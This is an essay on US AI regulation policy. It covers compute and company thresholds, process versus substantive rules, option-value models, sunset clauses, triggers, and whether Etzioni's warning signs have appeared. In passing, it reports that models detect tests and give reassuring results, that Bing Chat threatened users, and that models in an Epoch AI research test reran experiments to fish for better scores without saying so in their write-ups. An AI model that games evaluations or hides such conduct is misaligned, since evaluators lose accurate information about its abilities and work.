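Good evidence supports Newsom's point about small models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that its much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. The same model also does better when it can use more computing power to work through a problem, which a training threshold doesn't count. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this change makes progress harder for regulators to track and predict. When progress came mainly from larger training runs, they could see who was buying the computing power and roughly predict what the next model could do.

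Training computation is also getting harder to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether a developer should count failed runs or the computation used to generate artificial training data, and worried that states would answer such questions differently. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares laws and bills up to June 2026, finds that states and countries still disagree on key definitions and scope.

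But Newsom's alternative, evaluating a system's actual risks, is hard to write into law because a model's risks are unknown until someone tests it, and the law must specify beforehand who has to do the testing. SB 1047 used a model's size to decide which developers had to test, and the risk of critical harm to decide whether they could release the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan dislike computation thresholds, but they admit that nobody has found a better criterion based on a model's properties. They also point out that if a law applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

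The danger of small models is a reason to cover them as well as large ones. Where a model is deployed is also a poor guide to the worst cases, because someone planning a biological attack with a chatbot at home isn't using it in a high-risk setting. Newsom was right that size is a poor measure of danger, and the bill's size threshold would probably have needed replacing before long. But that is a weak reason to reject a bill that used size to decide which models to examine first.

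### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace it with a test based on the developer. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier. A covered company would have to account for its small models as well as its large ones, so a model like o1-mini would no longer fall outside the rules. The rules could also address dangers that don't come from any one model, such as a foreign government stealing an important algorithm or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

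They compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise continuously because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. AI systems in wide use need the same continuous attention, because attackers keep looking for ways around their safeguards. A drug, by contrast, doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve the drug itself.

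The proposal leaves open what covered companies would have to do. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, had suggested that private bodies, overseen by government, certify developers that volunteer, in exchange for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This protection would give companies a reason to join, but it would also weaken the liability that many opponents of ex ante rules rely on.

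Newsom's objection applies to companies as well as models. A small firm might build something dangerous for far less than $1 billion, especially if it starts from weights that a larger firm has published. Still, a company's spending changes more slowly than AI techniques do, and legislators can understand it more easily. Lawmakers can also combine tests. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a company revenue threshold to the computation threshold in SB 53, California's later bill on frontier AI.

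Regulating the company means giving up Etzioni's distinction between use and research, because the $1 billion test measures spending on research and development, and the rules would apply inside the developer's laboratories. But universities and start-ups could continue as before, which preserves much of what he wanted to protect. His rules on disclosure, privacy and bias would still be needed for the banks, employers and political campaigns that use AI, because most of them will never train a frontier model.

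## The case for acting before the evidence is complete

A spending threshold like Ball and Ramakrishnan's determines which companies a law covers, but not what they must do. One option is to make them disclose what they know, which is a much lighter duty than a licence or a ban. Supporters of early rules argue that disclosure makes sense even while nobody knows how dangerous AI is.

### The evidence dilemma

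The usual statement of the timing problem is the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that makes no policy recommendations. AI's capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may adopt measures that don't work or do harm, and may then be stuck with them. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. A United Nations scientific panel described the same problem in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

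This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, but Collingridge expected people to understand a technology better as it aged. Much of the evidence about AI is about models that companies have already replaced. Bengio and colleagues covered research published before December 2025, so they could not consider the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

Evidence is also much better for some risks than others. Bengio and colleagues find robust data on harms from AI-generated media, but researchers rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies for dangers that depend on future capabilities. Tests have become harder to trust because models now detect more often that they are being tested, and a model may produce a reassuring result only because it detected the test.

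### Biases in the evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high bar of proof steers lawmakers towards the risks that are easiest to study. Researchers can easily check whether a chatbot insults a group, and developers can train it not to. The chatbot may still describe people from that group in subtly worse terms, which is harder to detect. Effects on a whole society are even harder to study in a laboratory. A legislature that acted only on well-documented harms would deal with the insults but could neglect far more serious harms.

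A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown safely nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. Nine safe flights were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would complete nine in a row about 39% of the time.

Companies also hold much of the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it, so other developers could not learn from them.

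Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and found little sign that companies flood regulators with favourable studies. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did. This does not ease the worry about secrecy, because a company can leave its most important findings out of its comments.

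### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which would help to improve that understanding.

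This is the best answer to the evidence dilemma because it greatly reduces the harm of acting too early. If the danger from a type of model turns out to be imaginary, a ban will have deprived society of whatever the model could have done, while a registration rule will only have made some companies fill in unnecessary forms. Without such a rule, lawmakers might learn very little by waiting, since the companies could still be keeping the evidence to themselves three years later.

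Casper and colleagues propose fifteen measures, none of which depends on knowing which AI risks are real:

| Purpose | Measures |
|---|---|
| Know what exists | Register frontier models with the government; document their scale and intended behaviour; document the computing power used, its supplier and its location |
| Assess the danger | Report internal risk assessments; have an independent party assess the risks; report plans for reducing them |
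| Check the safeguards | Document security measures; document any procedures for shutting a model down |
| Follow what happens after release | Report on uses and impacts; report serious incidents; label AI-generated content |
| Make scrutiny possible | Give documents to authorities, and redacted versions to the public; let courts compare a company's documents with its peers'; protect whistleblowers; set up government institutes to study AI |

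"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy," published in February 2025, compared seven jurisdictions on fifteen policies for gathering evidence about AI risks. It found that the United States had fully adopted only one of them nationally, a government AI institute. None of the seven let courts compare a defendant's documentation with that of other AI developers.

Companies now have a reason not to put possible problems in writing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw, an opposing lawyer could later use the email to sway a jury. If every developer had to document its risks, keeping quiet would no longer be the safe choice. A court could also compare companies and see when one took fewer precautions than its rivals.

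Process rules also make an imprecise threshold, such as SB 1047's, easier to tolerate. If a law only requires registration, wrongly including a harmless model creates little burden. But such a law doesn't help with a dangerous model so small that its developer never has to report it.

SB 1047 contained both a process rule, which required a safety protocol, and a substantive rule, which banned the release of unreasonably risky models. Someone could accept Casper and colleagues' argument and support the protocol, but still want better evidence before supporting the ban.

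### How far the two sides agree

Casper and colleagues were partly answering *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a statement by seventeen academics, including Narayanan and Li, published five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The academics wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers adopted "highly committal policy". They also wanted research on marginal risk, the danger AI poses beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Casado wants to understand marginal risk before lawmakers depart from existing rules.

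Unlike Casado, they thought some new requirements would be useful in the meantime. They wrote that transparency requirements for advanced models would make it easier to analyse risks, and that a registry of capable models might help. They also wanted a way to report harm after a model's release. All three measures are on Casper and colleagues' list, and both groups accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone heavier rules.

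Researchers disagree about how much research should come before a disclosure law. Bommasani and colleagues called for more rigorous studies of which developers to cover and how much they should reveal, while Casper and colleagues would start with an imperfect threshold. Casper and colleagues also complain that the statement's milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, are so vague that nobody could tell when researchers had reached them. The statement also doesn't define "highly committal". A licence to train a model surely qualifies and a registry surely doesn't, but it's unclear whether a compulsory outside audit would.

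Casper and colleagues also criticize five of the seventeen for not disclosing ties to companies that regulation might affect. Readers should have known about those ties. But the statement supports transparency requirements that could apply to some of the same companies, so it doesn't look like an attempt to prevent regulation.

### The California Report

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academic leaders for advice on governing AI. This led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which appeared in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence includes prediction as well as observed harm, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive damage.

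Like Casper and colleagues, they draw on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels. Tobacco companies publicly emphasized doubt about the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed them. ExxonMobil's scientists modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Casper and colleagues also put a 1965 statement on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action beside a 2024 letter against SB 1047, then ask readers to guess which is which.

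The similar wording proves little, because people with a good reason to want more evidence sound much like people who are stalling. The dangers of tobacco and fossil fuels also turned out to be real, so these cases can't show how often early warnings are right. The California Report cautions against assuming that AI companies have the same motives, and AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* notes that some AI leaders publicize the risks of their own technology. The history is better evidence for requiring disclosure than for any particular view of AI's dangers. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies knew things the public didn't, and a duty to reveal them could have brought the evidence out much sooner.

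The California Report bases several recommendations on this lesson. It calls for more public information about how developers obtain data, manage risks, secure their models, test them before release and track their use. In a 2024 index, fourteen major developers scored an average of 31% for transparency about reducing risks and 15% for transparency about their models' effects after release.

Outside researchers would get legal protection for testing models in good faith, because many companies' terms of service forbid such tests. Whistleblower protection might cover contractors as well as employees, and might apply to reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal. For example, a company may not break any law by releasing a model without following its own safety policy.

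The California Report recommends requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. Regulators would start with a short list of harms and revise it as they learned more. Such a system can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but only if people use it. Compliance has been low even in some mandatory systems, such as the one for adverse reactions to vaccines. California's SB 53 later made safety frameworks and incident reports legal requirements for some developers.

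Support for this approach has since spread beyond California. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points on which AI researchers from around the world agree, states that governments could greatly help research by setting up reporting systems for frontier developers.

### Why companies may not slow down alone

Information won't help much if a company sees a danger but carries on because its rivals will. Musk made this argument to the governors in 2017, and Coxon described the same pressure in 2026.

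Suppose two companies have competing models ready, and proper safety tests would take three months. If only one company runs the tests, its rival can start selling three months earlier. Each company may therefore do better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both ran them. A binding rule solves this by requiring both to run the tests, so neither gains on the other.

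Bengio and colleagues agree that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing risks. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures are voluntary, and a study of earlier promises found that companies kept them unevenly. We would expect this if competition leads companies to put speed first, although ordinary carelessness could produce the same result.

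Customers may weaken the pressure, since a bank might pay more for a model it can trust. A national rule also can't bind foreign rivals. More fundamentally, the argument supports applying a safety rule to every competitor, but someone still has to show that the tests would catch enough problems to justify a three-month delay.

Competition also discourages disclosure, because a company that publishes its failures looks worse than one that hides them. The California Report predicts that common standards and outside checks would reverse this, since everyone could then see which company's safety practices were falling behind.

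### The economists' statement of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers released *We Must Act Now*, a statement organized by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. It has more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (Deutscher, 2026) lists former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, investor Vinod Khosla and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among the signatories. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed (Lichtenberg, 2026).

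The signatories quoted in MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) think AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They are concerned with jobs and living standards, not extinction. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects and build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people. Korinek argued in the announcement for acting soon because "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

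The statement's request for "guardrails" is much less specific than the call for a new regulatory approach described in Deutscher's headline, because the word could mean anything from a licensing system to a reporting duty. The statement is good evidence that many economists want to prepare before AI's effects are clear, but it doesn't help much in choosing between bills. Some signatories also have a stake in the outcome. UVA Darden (2026) reports that Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia and leads a team at Anthropic that studies AI's economic effects.

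### Empty paperwork and slippery slopes

A company could comply fully with a documentation rule and still leave outsiders unable to tell whether its account was accurate. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) compares what various policies guarantee to regulators, courts and the public. An AI bulletin for insurers in US states guarantees only documentation. The European Union's AI Act also guarantees documentation for high-risk systems, but it provides access to the model and its training data only on request or in some cases.

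The California Report calls this danger "transparency washing" and recommends public disclosure and a plan for using the information. Independent testing would probably help more, because it lets someone check a company's claims against the model, but it is less reliable if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to assess in detail how the new transparency laws were affecting companies' practices or harm.

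Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about cost by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed to the most burdensome measures, such as risk assessments. That is less reassuring for smaller developers, and governments have costs too. The California Report cites an estimate that the federal system for mandatory cyber incident reporting will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though it projects far greater benefits.

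Another objection is that disclosure will lead to heavier rules. Casper and colleagues admit that this can happen, but say it would only be because the information had persuaded policymakers. That is too optimistic, since a single alarming incident report could persuade a legislature to pass a bad law. Still, hiding the report would be a poor way to prevent that, because lawmakers would then have to rely on rumours and leaks. Requiring them to renew a reporting law after a few years would be a better safeguard.

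A weak first step can also prevent stronger ones. In 1966 the first federal tobacco rule required cigarette packets to carry one line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and opposed a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. According to the California Report, weak federal regulation then preempted stronger efforts by the states. A modest federal disclosure law for AI could have the same effect if Congress barred the states from going further.

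## When uncertainty favours waiting and when it favours acting

When AI's dangers are uncertain, the choice between waiting and acting depends on which mistake people could undo and whether they would learn anything by waiting. Acting can produce a mistaken federal law that blocks stronger state laws for decades, while waiting can allow harm that nobody is able to reverse.

### Option value

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam, and research might soon show that the valley contains valuable plants. If the government builds now, it loses the chance to use that result. If it builds because the benefits exceed the costs on average, it ignores this loss and overvalues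 the dam.

In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) describe the correction as a shadow tax on development. If the dam is still worth building after the tax, the government should build it, even though nobody can undo it. The OECD points out that option value depends on an opportunity to learn, as well as on uncertainty and irreversibility.

The chance of permanent damage is a reason to act early, and the legal scholar Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, treats it as an argument for precaution, in which society pays a premium to stay flexible while information arrives. But policies can be irreversible too, as Pindyck (1998) stresses in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. If a law makes power stations install equipment to clean their smoke, repealing the law won't get the money back, and the chance of wasting that money is a reason to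 wait.

With AI, both waiting and acting can do harm that can't be undone. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public, and a start-up that closes because of a needless licensing requirement may never reopen. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct applies to both cases, but lawmakers can't use it to choose when each option has effects they can't reverse.

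### A worked example

Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and unregulated, it causes 40 units of harm in each of two periods. A rule prevents the harm but costs 5 units per period. After the first period, everyone learns whether the technology is dangerous.

Assume first that a rule stops the harm no matter when lawmakers adopt it, and that they can repeal it. If they wait, the expected harm in period one is 10% of 40, or 4. In period two they regulate only if the technology is dangerous, which adds 10% of 5, or 0.5, for a total expected loss of 4.5. If they regulate at once, the rule causes a loss of 5 in period one. They keep it only if the technology is dangerous, which again adds 0.5, for a total of 5.5. Waiting has the lower expected loss, so they should wait.

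Suppose that any harm that begins in period one continues whatever anyone does. Waiting then costs 4 in each period, 8 in total, while acting still costs 5.5, so they should act. But if they also can never repeal the rule, acting costs 5 in each period, 10 in total, and they should wait.

| Can a rule stop harm that has begun? | Can lawmakers repeal the rule? | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting | Act if the chance of danger is above |
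|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4.5 | 5.5 | 12.5% |
| No | Yes | 8 | 5.5 | 6.7% |
| No | No | 8 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Yes | No | 4.5 | 10 | 22.2% |

The last column shows the threshold probability of danger above which acting would be better than waiting. Permanent harm nearly halves that threshold, and a permanent rule raises it again. Having a threshold somewhat weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, because lawmakers need to know only whether the risk is above it. But that can be hard to judge too, since estimates in the forecasting tournament fell on both sides of 6.7%.

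The results also depend on lawmakers learning the truth after period one. If they learn nothing, they face the same choice in period two, between paying 5 and accepting an expected harm of 4. They would leave the technology alone, so waiting costs 8 in every row. Acting costs at least 9, because repealing the rule after period one still leaves the expected harm of 4 in period two. The second row therefore changes from acting to waiting, since a temporary rule was worth having there only because lawmakers would soon learn whether they needed it.

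If the chance of danger were 20%, the expected harm would be 8 per period, and lawmakers who expected to learn nothing should regulate at once and keep the rule. Waiting for evidence makes sense only if someone is producing it. The example also gives a rough value for the disclosure rules that Casper and colleagues propose. A rule that revealed the truth after period one would be worth 3.5 in the first row and 2.5 in the second.

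### When more uncertainty favours waiting

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through a case with more realistic numbers. A factory emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and each accumulated ton does $20 of damage a year. In ten years the damage will be either $10 or $30 a ton, with equal probability. Ending the emissions costs $2 billion.

An ordinary cost-benefit calculation shows a net benefit of $500 million from ending the emissions now. But waiting ten years is better by $87 million, because there is an even chance of learning that the policy isn't worth its cost. If the pollutant breaks down at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better if a later government that repeals the policy can recover more than about 75% of its cost. If it can recover 90%, the advantage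 is $98 million.

Pindyck then makes the future less certain by changing the two possible damages to $0 and $40. The advantage of waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million, because society would regret the spending more if the damage turned out to be $0. Raising the higher damage from $30 to $40 doesn't affect the timing, because society would want the policy in either case.

Pindyck kept the average damage at $20, so his result doesn't necessarily make deep uncertainty about AI a reason to wait. If new evidence makes the worst outcomes look worse and leaves the best ones unchanged, the average harm rises too, and the case for acting may get stronger.

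### Models of AI adoption

Economists have since built models of AI itself. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that improves faster than the one it replaces but might cause a disaster. In their model, some of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back after a disaster, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology is. People learn about the risk just by seeing years pass without a disaster, however few sectors use the technology.

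In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of ever causing a disaster, and if it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and would suffer damage worth one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

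If a technology could do large damage, it should spread more slowly the faster it improves, because faster improvement makes a disaster more damaging, while a short delay gives up little of a very large future gain. If the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

Companies adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector would correct this. If that is impractical, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date is still better than no regulation. This is close to Etzioni's preference for regulating uses, and it requires regulators to know which uses are most dangerous. The model is of little use for judging rules on training, because the technology in the model improves at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it.

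Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed the assumption about learning and often reached the opposite conclusion. Gans assumes that people discover harm by using AI, and that more use makes discovery more likely. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best rate of adoption in the first of two periods, both under this assumption and under "lab learning", in which evidence arrives without any use. An optimist here is someone who already expects AI's benefits to exceed its harms.

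| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

In the worked example, if the chance of danger is 15% and both the harm and the rule are reversible, the better choice depends on how lawmakers learn whether the technology is dangerous. If they will find out even when no one uses it, they should act, because acting has a total cost of 5.75 and waiting has a total cost of 6.75. If they can find out only through use, a rule that prevents use also prevents learning. Lawmakers would then keep the rule in place at a total cost of 10, so allowing the technology for one period would be better, at 6.75.

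In 1985, Fisher and Hanemann distinguished between learning that requires development and learning that doesn't. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study a valley's plants without flooding it. Fisher and Hanemann also asked how much development it takes to learn something. If a small trial reveals nearly as much as a full release, the need to learn by doing justifies only the trial.

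The kind of learning that applies to AI depends on the harm. Gans expects laboratory tests to work less well when people's behaviour matters, since a social media algorithm can look harmless until it is widely used. Laboratory tests are much better suited to checking whether a model can help a non-expert make a biological weapon, and releasing the model to find out would be reckless. But laboratory evidence is less reliable when models can detect that they are being tested.

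### Speed limits and safety research

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a case where people can learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. A company decides how far to scale up the technology and can't scale it back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares too little about harm to others or gains too much from success. They prove that the regulator can get the best worst-case result by capping how far the company may go in each period and basing each new cap on the latest evidence.

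The company can go slower than the cap. If it does, it has probably learned something worrying or wants to keep its options open, and society gains from its caution. The regulator has no reason to abandon the policy later, so it doesn't have to bind itself in advance. This makes a cap more practical than a policy that works only if future governments keep an inconvenient promise. But the guarantee covers only what the company might know or want. The regulator still has to start with an estimate of how likely the technology is to be dangerous, and two regulators with different estimates could set very different caps.

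Waiting can also give researchers time to make a technology safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk each frontier company may create, for example at 1% a month. Gan asks whether a regulator could keep to a similar cap without delaying AI by more than a year, about the time a rival country would need to catch up.

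That depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company puts all its computing power into safety, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both limits. Under one plan, the company does safety research first and then resumes development, and the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. These figures are illustrations, because Gan took the inputs from the forecasters' judgements, not data.

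### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. In the worked example, it can cut the cost of acting from 10 to 5.5 by making a permanent rule temporary. Pindyck cites a similar finding by the economist Charles Kolstad that temporary limits on greenhouse gas emissions do better than permanent ones. Congress can also put an expiry date on a ban on rules, as the Great American AI Act would with its three-year preemption of state laws.

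An expiry date can't recover what companies have already spent on complying. It also replaces the risk that lawmakers leave a useless rule in place with the risk that they let a necessary one lapse. In the example, each 10% chance of keeping a useless rule adds 0.45 to the cost of acting, and each 10% chance of losing a necessary one adds 0.35. An expiry date is therefore slightly better if the two failures are equally likely, but the example can't show how often legislatures make either mistake. If the harm were 400 a period instead of 40, a 10% chance of losing a necessary rule would add 3.95, so an expiry date suits a rule against moderate harm much better than one against catastrophe.

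### Triggers

A trigger has the form "if a model can do X, then Y applies". Lawmakers write the rule today, but most of its cost arises only if the condition is met. This makes triggers an attractive compromise for people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous, since someone who expects the condition never to be met should also expect the rule to cost very little.

If a rule can stop harm that has already begun, a trigger saves the time lawmakers would otherwise spend debating after the evidence arrives. If the rule can't, the trigger has to work before the harm begins. Suppose a test in period one catches a dangerous technology in time in 90% of cases. Leaving aside the cost of the test and any false alarms, the trigger then costs 1.7, compared with 5.5 for regulating at once. If the test catches only 20% of cases, the trigger costs 6.6, which is worse than regulating at once.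 The two options cost the same when the test catches about 36% of cases, or about 94% if the harm is ten times as large. A test that is good enough for an ordinary danger may therefore be too unreliable for a catastrophic one.

A test can fail by finding a danger too late as well as by missing it. Gan finds that a pause can't repair an earlier breach of the risk cap. The computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, so if regulators noticed a year late that a model had crossed a threshold, developers might already be training models with four times as much computing power. Regulators could be late because a company didn't look, because the model detected the test, or because users found a new way to get more out of an old model.

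Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before a virus has spread, when the evidence is thinnest. The case for closing them can weaken as the evidence improves. They also observe that current AI frameworks have ways to adapt but don't specify what information would prompt a change. A trigger does specify this, but it helps only if the measure it uses is a good sign of danger. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that lawmakers allow for replacing the measure behind a threshold, as well as updating the threshold's value.

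Regulators can allow for delay by setting the threshold well below the level they fear, but this causes more false alarms. In the example, a false alarm causes a loss of 5, because lawmakers repeal the rule after one period. Missing a real danger whose harm can't be stopped causes a loss 70 greater than catching it, so regulators could accept up to fourteen false alarms for each extra danger they caught in time.

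## Whether the warning signs have appeared

A trigger works only if its warning sign appears before the harm. The four warning signs that Etzioni proposed in 2020, which he called canaries, are informal triggers. He argued that people could put off worrying about superintelligence until one of them appeared, and would then have "ample time" to prepare. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints his wording in full. By that wording, AI has met one of the signs, has arguably met another in a few cities, and has met parts of the other two.

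### Conversation

Etzioni said he would count an AI that could hold "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic" as a warning sign. That sign has appeared, since ordinary chatbots have done this for years.

Etzioni had illustrated how far away it was with a Winograd schema, the puzzle about the trophy and the carry-on that Alexa couldn't solve. But *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) reports that language models had passed 90% on such puzzles by 2019, close to the human score. His example was therefore already out of date when he published his article in 2020.

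The sign also turned out to mean less than he expected. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni* warned that the puzzles' format is so rigid that a program might do well on them without being good at much else. The full Turing test, which Etzioni thought only a human-level machine could pass, has a similar weakness. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at once. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, yet that model was nowhere near able to do most people's jobs.

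### Driverless cars

Etzioni wanted companies to deploy limited self-driving cars as soon as they reduced accidents, but he said the warning sign would appear "only when human-level driving is achieved". Waymo's low crash rate alone therefore does not show that the sign has appeared.

Whether self-driving cars have reached human level depends on whether that means driving as safely as a person or in as many places. Waymo's figures suggest that its cars are safer than people where they operate, but by April 2026 only ten American cities had authorized driverless cars. A person who learns to drive in Phoenix can cope with snow in Norway. Etzioni's example of a person in a wheelchair crossing the street was about unusual situations, which suggests that he cared about range as well as safety. On that reading the cars haven't met his test, though a reasonable person could say they have.

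### AI doctors

In October 2026 *Science* published Microsoft's study of an AI system called MAI-DxO. Microsoft AI's summary, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), explains that the system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

| Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% |
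| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials on the very hard cases, but a generalist would normally send such a patient to a specialist, so the emergency cases are the fairer comparison. The AI still outperformed the physicians by 33 percentage points.

This warning sign hasn't appeared as Etzioni worded it. He required an AI doctor to approximate a human doctor's abilities "across a wide range of tasks and unanticipated circumstances". The study covers questioning and diagnosis, far more than the scan-reading he dismissed as a small part of the job. But it used simulated patients, who don't leave out embarrassing symptoms or stop taking their pills. It is strong evidence that AI can outperform generalists at diagnosis, but weak evidence about the rest of a doctor's work.

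### Formulating learning problems

The first warning sign on Etzioni's list is the automatic formulation of learning problems. It is the sign most closely connected to superintelligence, because an AI that could decide what it needed to learn, and then learn it, could improve itself. In 2020 he wrote that machines did not "even remotely" replicate people's ability to identify, frame and shape such problems.

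Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a test close to this, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The group gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on AI chips and told them to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments, study the results and try again. The test compared their work with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

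Neither model came close to matching the human method. Sol achieved 35% of its gain on a generous count, but Sol's method made training much slower, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Most of what worked seemed to come from older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments to get a better score by luck, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither model made this clear in its write-up. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training also failed to match its result, so they had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one.

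Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast. The test was only one task, and an unusually hard one, since most human researchers never invent a method that good either. Other evidence on judgement is similar. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models which played a complex board game repeatedly showed little sign of learning from experience. This is evidence against the view that AI can already learn as Etzioni's student driver does, by noticing what went wrong and practising it.

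But AI can speed up research a great deal without choosing the problems. METR spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 times, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It drops to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included.

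Anthropic has also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, but calculates that coding agents had at least doubled how much a researcher there could get done. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation.

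AI systems now do much of what Etzioni said they couldn't remotely do, though people still choose most of the problems worth solving. By his wording, this sign hasn't fully appeared, but his claim that the canary is not "anywhere close to dying" is out of date.

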